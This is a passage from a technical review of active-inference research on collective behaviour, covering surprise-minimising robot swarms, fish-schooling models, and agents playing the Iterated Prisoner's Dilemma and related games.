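A false sensor reading can make an agent leave a line and break it, while a scattered agent that moves by mistake changes little. Kaiser and Hamann describe this as adaptation, because evolution selects patterns that withstand errors. But random dispersion also requires the least organisation of any pattern. An agent counts as dispersed if no neighbour is directly beside it, or if at most one of the eight surrounding cells is occupied. About 45% of agents placed at random on this grid would qualify. With noisy sensors, the swarm lost its more elaborate conventions and did only slightly better than the fixed prediction.

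Without noise, a swarm could repair an established pattern. After removing 12 agents from a swarm that had formed lines, Kaiser and Hamann found 69.3% of the remaining agents in lines. After another 500 steps, 79.5% were in lines, close to the original 82.0%. When they instead moved 12 agents to random places, the share recovered from 47.9% to 83.5% on average. This resilience would be valuable if the pattern were useful, but it would also make an unwanted pattern hard to get rid of.

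The designer can choose the pattern by fixing some of the predictions. Kaiser and Hamann set the four predictions for the cells directly ahead and behind to "occupied" and evolved the rest. On the 20 × 20 grid, the share of runs that formed lines rose from 25% to 90%, and on the 15 × 15 grid from 20% to 36%. When they fixed all 14 predictions, every run on both grids formed lines. The fixed values work like a preference prior, and Kaiser and Hamann accept that fixing them amounts to a special kind of task reward.

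### Do other robots keep the world active?

Kaiser and Hamann use their results to answer the dark-room problem. They argue that a lone agent in a static room has nothing to respond to, but the members of a swarm are part of one another's environment. One robot's movement changes what another perceives, which can trigger further activity.

The grid is an unstable environment while the agents are still unsettled. But they all carry the same networks, selected for the same accuracy, so they share an interest in ending the activity. The grid would remain unstable for one agent among random walkers, but it becomes stable once a group of surprise minimisers has settled. The agents organise the initial disorder, and the result is a collective version of the dark room.

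Experiments with simulated wheeled robots gave similar results. In swarms of ten, median prediction accuracy was at least 0.88, compared with at most 0.58 for randomly generated networks. Most of the evolved swarms ended up stopped or circling on the spot, while the random networks produced more varied behaviour. Many of the stopped robots had driven up to a neighbour or to the edge of the arena, where a safety routine halted them, which kept their sensor readings constant.

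Kaiser and Hamann then gave four simulated robots small wooden cubes to push. Accuracy reached at least 0.97, but most swarms still drove in small circles. Some pushed cubes around the arena and left them in small clusters, because the safety routine turned a robot away at the boundary or when it was pushing too many cubes. The clusters therefore reflect the designers' safety rules at least as much as the reward.

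In the final experiment, four real robots evolved their networks while driving, in runs of about 65 minutes. One of five runs failed because of connection errors. In the other four, median accuracy reached 0.91. Three of those swarms cleared the cubes out of the way early on and learned to drive in circles, and the fourth drove backwards. The method therefore works on real hardware, with noisy sensors and no simulator.

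Kaiser and Hamann concede that minimising surprise may not explicitly encourage exploration or interesting behaviour, and rely on a careful choice of environment, sensors and actions. Their results fit this description. Other agents can create disorder at the start, but lasting disorder has to come from something that does not share their reward.

### Schools that expect a certain distance

A group can stay in motion if its members expect to move relative to one another in a particular way. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) models schools of fish as groups of active inference agents. Each agent has an expectation about its distance to its neighbours and steers to keep its observations in line with that expectation. Traditional models of schooling instead give each animal explicit forces, such as attraction to distant neighbours and repulsion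 from close ones.

An agent divides its field of view into four sectors of 60 degrees each. In each sector it senses the average distance to neighbours within 5 units, and how fast that distance is changing. Its internal model says that the distance always drifts back towards a set value η, which is 1 unit in the default version. For a single sector, the heading v changes according to

dv/dt = π (y′ − μ′) Δr,

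where y′ is the observed rate of change of the distance, μ′ is the rate the agent expects, and Δr is an average of the directions to its neighbours. The precision π expresses how reliable the agent takes its readings to be.

Suppose the agent expects its distance from its neighbours to move towards 1 unit, at a rate per second equal to half the remaining gap. This example ignores the adjustments the agent makes to its beliefs. When its neighbours are 1.5 units away, it expects the distance to shrink by 0.25 units per second. If the distance stays constant, the error is +0.25 and the agent turns towards them. When they are 0.6 units away, it expects the distance to grow by 0.2 units per second. If the distance stays constant, the error is −0.2 and the agent turns away. The same expectation therefore produces both attraction and repulsion, and the agent switches between them at the distance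 η, which is 1 unit here.

Simulated groups of 50 agents moved in three main ways: travelling together in one direction, circling a common centre (*milling*) or swarming without order. As sensory precision (the weight agents gave their sensory input) increased, groups tended to change from travelling to milling. At very high precision, they travelled in one direction again and were likely to break up. They also broke up at very low precision.

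These movements are much more interesting than robots driving in circles, but the built-in expectations account for most of the difference. The agents do not learn η from experience, so they can't adapt to isolation by coming to expect it. They also control only their heading, so they can't stop. Heins and colleagues present the model as free of explicit behavioural rules or goals, but the expected distance has the same function as the attraction and repulsion rules in older models. The advantage of their model is that one principle yields those rules and explains how their strength should depend on uncertainty.

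The role of expectations is even clearer when designers use them to steer a group to a target. Heins and colleagues gave some members of a 30-agent group a second expectation, that their distance to a target 10 units away would shrink to zero, which made being away from the target surprising. A trial succeeded if the group came within 0.25 units of the target in 15 seconds without breaking up. The success rate rose with the share of informed agents and was highest when agents gave a moderate weight to their neighbours. Too much weight overwhelmed the informed agents' influence, and too little let the group split.

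In a last experiment, the agents minimised free energy to keep adjusting one part of their model, their estimate of how smoothly their sensor noise varied. The researchers then gave between 1 and 25 of the 50 agents a false signal mimicking an approaching predator. Groups that could adjust this estimate turned more sharply than those that could not, and their response depended more strongly on how many agents had received the signal. So learning to reduce surprise can make a group more responsive, at least when η stays fixed. Throughout the study, the researchers excluded trials in which the group broke up, so the measurements of movement describe only groups that stayed together.

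### Payoffs as expectations

Active inference can make one convention better than another by building the payoffs into the preference prior. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) does this with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, treating each as the natural logarithm of a prior probability, up to an additive constant.

| Outcome for the agent | Payoff | Prior probability | Surprise (bits) |
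|---|---|---|---|
| It defects and its partner cooperates | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0.24 | 2.08 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0.09 | 3.52 |
| It cooperates and its partner defects | 1 | 0.03 | 4.96 |

Because the prior is fixed, mutual defection still carries 3.52 bits of surprise however often it happens.

The agents do not know at first how their partner will respond. They learn from each round how the last outcome and their own action affect the next outcome, and they choose the action with the lower expected free energy. Two identical agents that always take the better-scoring action defect at first, then switch back and forth between defection and cooperation, and finally cooperate for good. Lasting cooperation begins after about one and a half times as many rounds as the switching does, and both begin sooner if the agents learn faster.

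The agents try cooperation because expected free energy in this model, which is the same divergence that Schwartenbeck and colleagues use, favours uncertain outcomes as well as high payoffs. In payoff units, an even chance between two outcomes adds ln 2 = 0.69 to an action's score. At the start, cooperating scores (3 + 1)/2 + 0.69 = 2.69, and defecting scores (4 + 2)/2 + 0.69 = 3.69. As rounds of mutual defection pass, the agent lowers its estimate q of the probability that its partner will cooperate when it defects. Its expected payoff from defecting is 2 + 2q, which is always above the 2 it expects from cooperating, which it has not yet tried. But as the agent becomes more certain of the outcome of defecting, the uncertainty term for that action shrinks. At q ≈ 0.14, the two scores are equal, and the agent tries cooperating. An agent that considered only expected payoff, or only its surprise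 under the prior, would have continued to defect.

Because the agents are copies of each other, both make the change in the same round. Each therefore sees its cooperation met with cooperation and its defection met with defection, and learns that cooperating gives a payoff of 3 and defecting a payoff of 2. They end up with Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise.

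When two agents learn at different rates, the faster learner tries cooperation first, while its partner is still defecting. The faster learner gets the worst outcome and becomes less willing to try again, and its partner learns that defecting leads to a good outcome. Demekas and colleagues found that some of these pairs later happened to cooperate in the same round and went on to establish cooperation, while others defected permanently. When agents chose their actions with some randomness, cooperation developed for more combinations of learning rates, because chance could break the run of defections. Similar rates generally helped, although the pattern was complicated.

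These results are good evidence that agents with preferences can escape from mutual defection, but weaker evidence that a population of different agents would. The model also had no reward for learning about the partner, and such a reward could affect when agents experiment with cooperation.

### Good for each agent and good for the group

Some games have several equilibria, and one can be better for everyone than another. In a stag hunt, for example, each player can catch a hare alone or join the others in hunting a stag, which is worth more but succeeds only if enough players take part. If the hunt needs all three players in a group, one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, so all three may stay with hares. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024), Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré studied games with several equilibria, using agents that hold explicit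 beliefs about the other players. They found that agents that each minimised their own expected free energy did not necessarily minimise that of the group as a whole.

Hyland and colleagues study this gap formally in *Free-Energy Equilibria*. Their agents minimise a free energy that measures how far their beliefs about the future diverge from their preferences. A *free-energy equilibrium* applies the idea of equilibrium to such agents, including ones with limited rationality or wrong models of the world. Hyland and colleagues compare this equilibrium with the outcome that minimises free energy for all the agents jointly.

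The table of prior probabilities above gives a simple example of the difference. Suppose each agent tries only to minimise its own surprise under its preference prior. If both cooperate, their combined surprise is 4.16 bits, the lowest of any outcome, but this is not an equilibrium because each could lower its own surprise from 2.08 to 0.64 by defecting. If both defect, neither can improve alone, because cooperating would raise its own surprise from 3.52 to 4.96. Mutual defection is therefore the equilibrium, although its combined surprise of 7.04 bits is the highest of any outcome.

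Two theoretical papers try to connect individual and collective free energy more closely. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) defines a free energy for the whole system over its possible *coalitions*, or groups of agents that act together. Each agent minimises its own free energy, and the system's behaviour follows from a probability distribution over coalitions. The paper claims that this makes Bayesian inference, the theory of stochastic games and statistical physics equivalent descriptions of such a system. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) develops the same framework and makes explicit how a coalition's energy depends on precision.

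Both use the *Harsanyi dividend*, which measures what a coalition achieves beyond the contributions of its smaller parts. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting, and the pair can earn 6 by cooperating, so the pair's dividend is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. A positive dividend means the agents could gain by working together.

The later work builds its joint policy by having the chosen coalition carry out its best coordinated plan. This assumes that the agents can change plans together, which two agents stuck in mutual defection cannot do by acting separately. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the pair's best plan is mutual cooperation, but this is not an equilibrium because each agent would gain 2 points by defecting alone.

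### Planning for the other agent

Before acting, an agent could instead predict how its partner will respond. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends a planning method that scores each action by its preference term, its information gain and the average score of what may follow. With theory of mind, a model of what another agent believes and wants, the planner alternates between its own possible actions and the other agent's, and predicts what each would observe. The search grows quickly. If both agents have five actions, looking two moves ahead for each gives 5⁴ = 625 action sequences, before counting different observations.

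Theory of mind improves such an agent's predictions without changing its objective. The agent could start cooperating if it predicted that its partner would follow, but it could also predict that its partner will keep defecting, which would give it a stronger reason to defect.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) changes the objective as well. Each agent keeps a separate model of its partner, uses it to estimate the partner's expected free energy for each action the agent is considering, and includes that estimate in its own decision. According to the paper, active inference provides a common unit in which an agent can trade off its own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of learning about its partner.

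In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent adds λ times its partner's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1 + λ, so it cooperates if λ is above 1/4. In a single round without a surprise penalty, cooperation is therefore better whatever the partner does when λ is above 2/3, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

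A penalty for unfamiliar outcomes can still keep such agents defecting. When λ = 1, an agent gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. After nine rounds of mutual defection, cooperating alone would raise the combined payoff from 2 to 5, a gain of 3 points, but would also raise the agent's surprise by 3.32 bits. An agent that looks only one round ahead will therefore continue to defect. After six rounds, the extra surprise would have been only 2.81 bits, and the agent would have cooperated.
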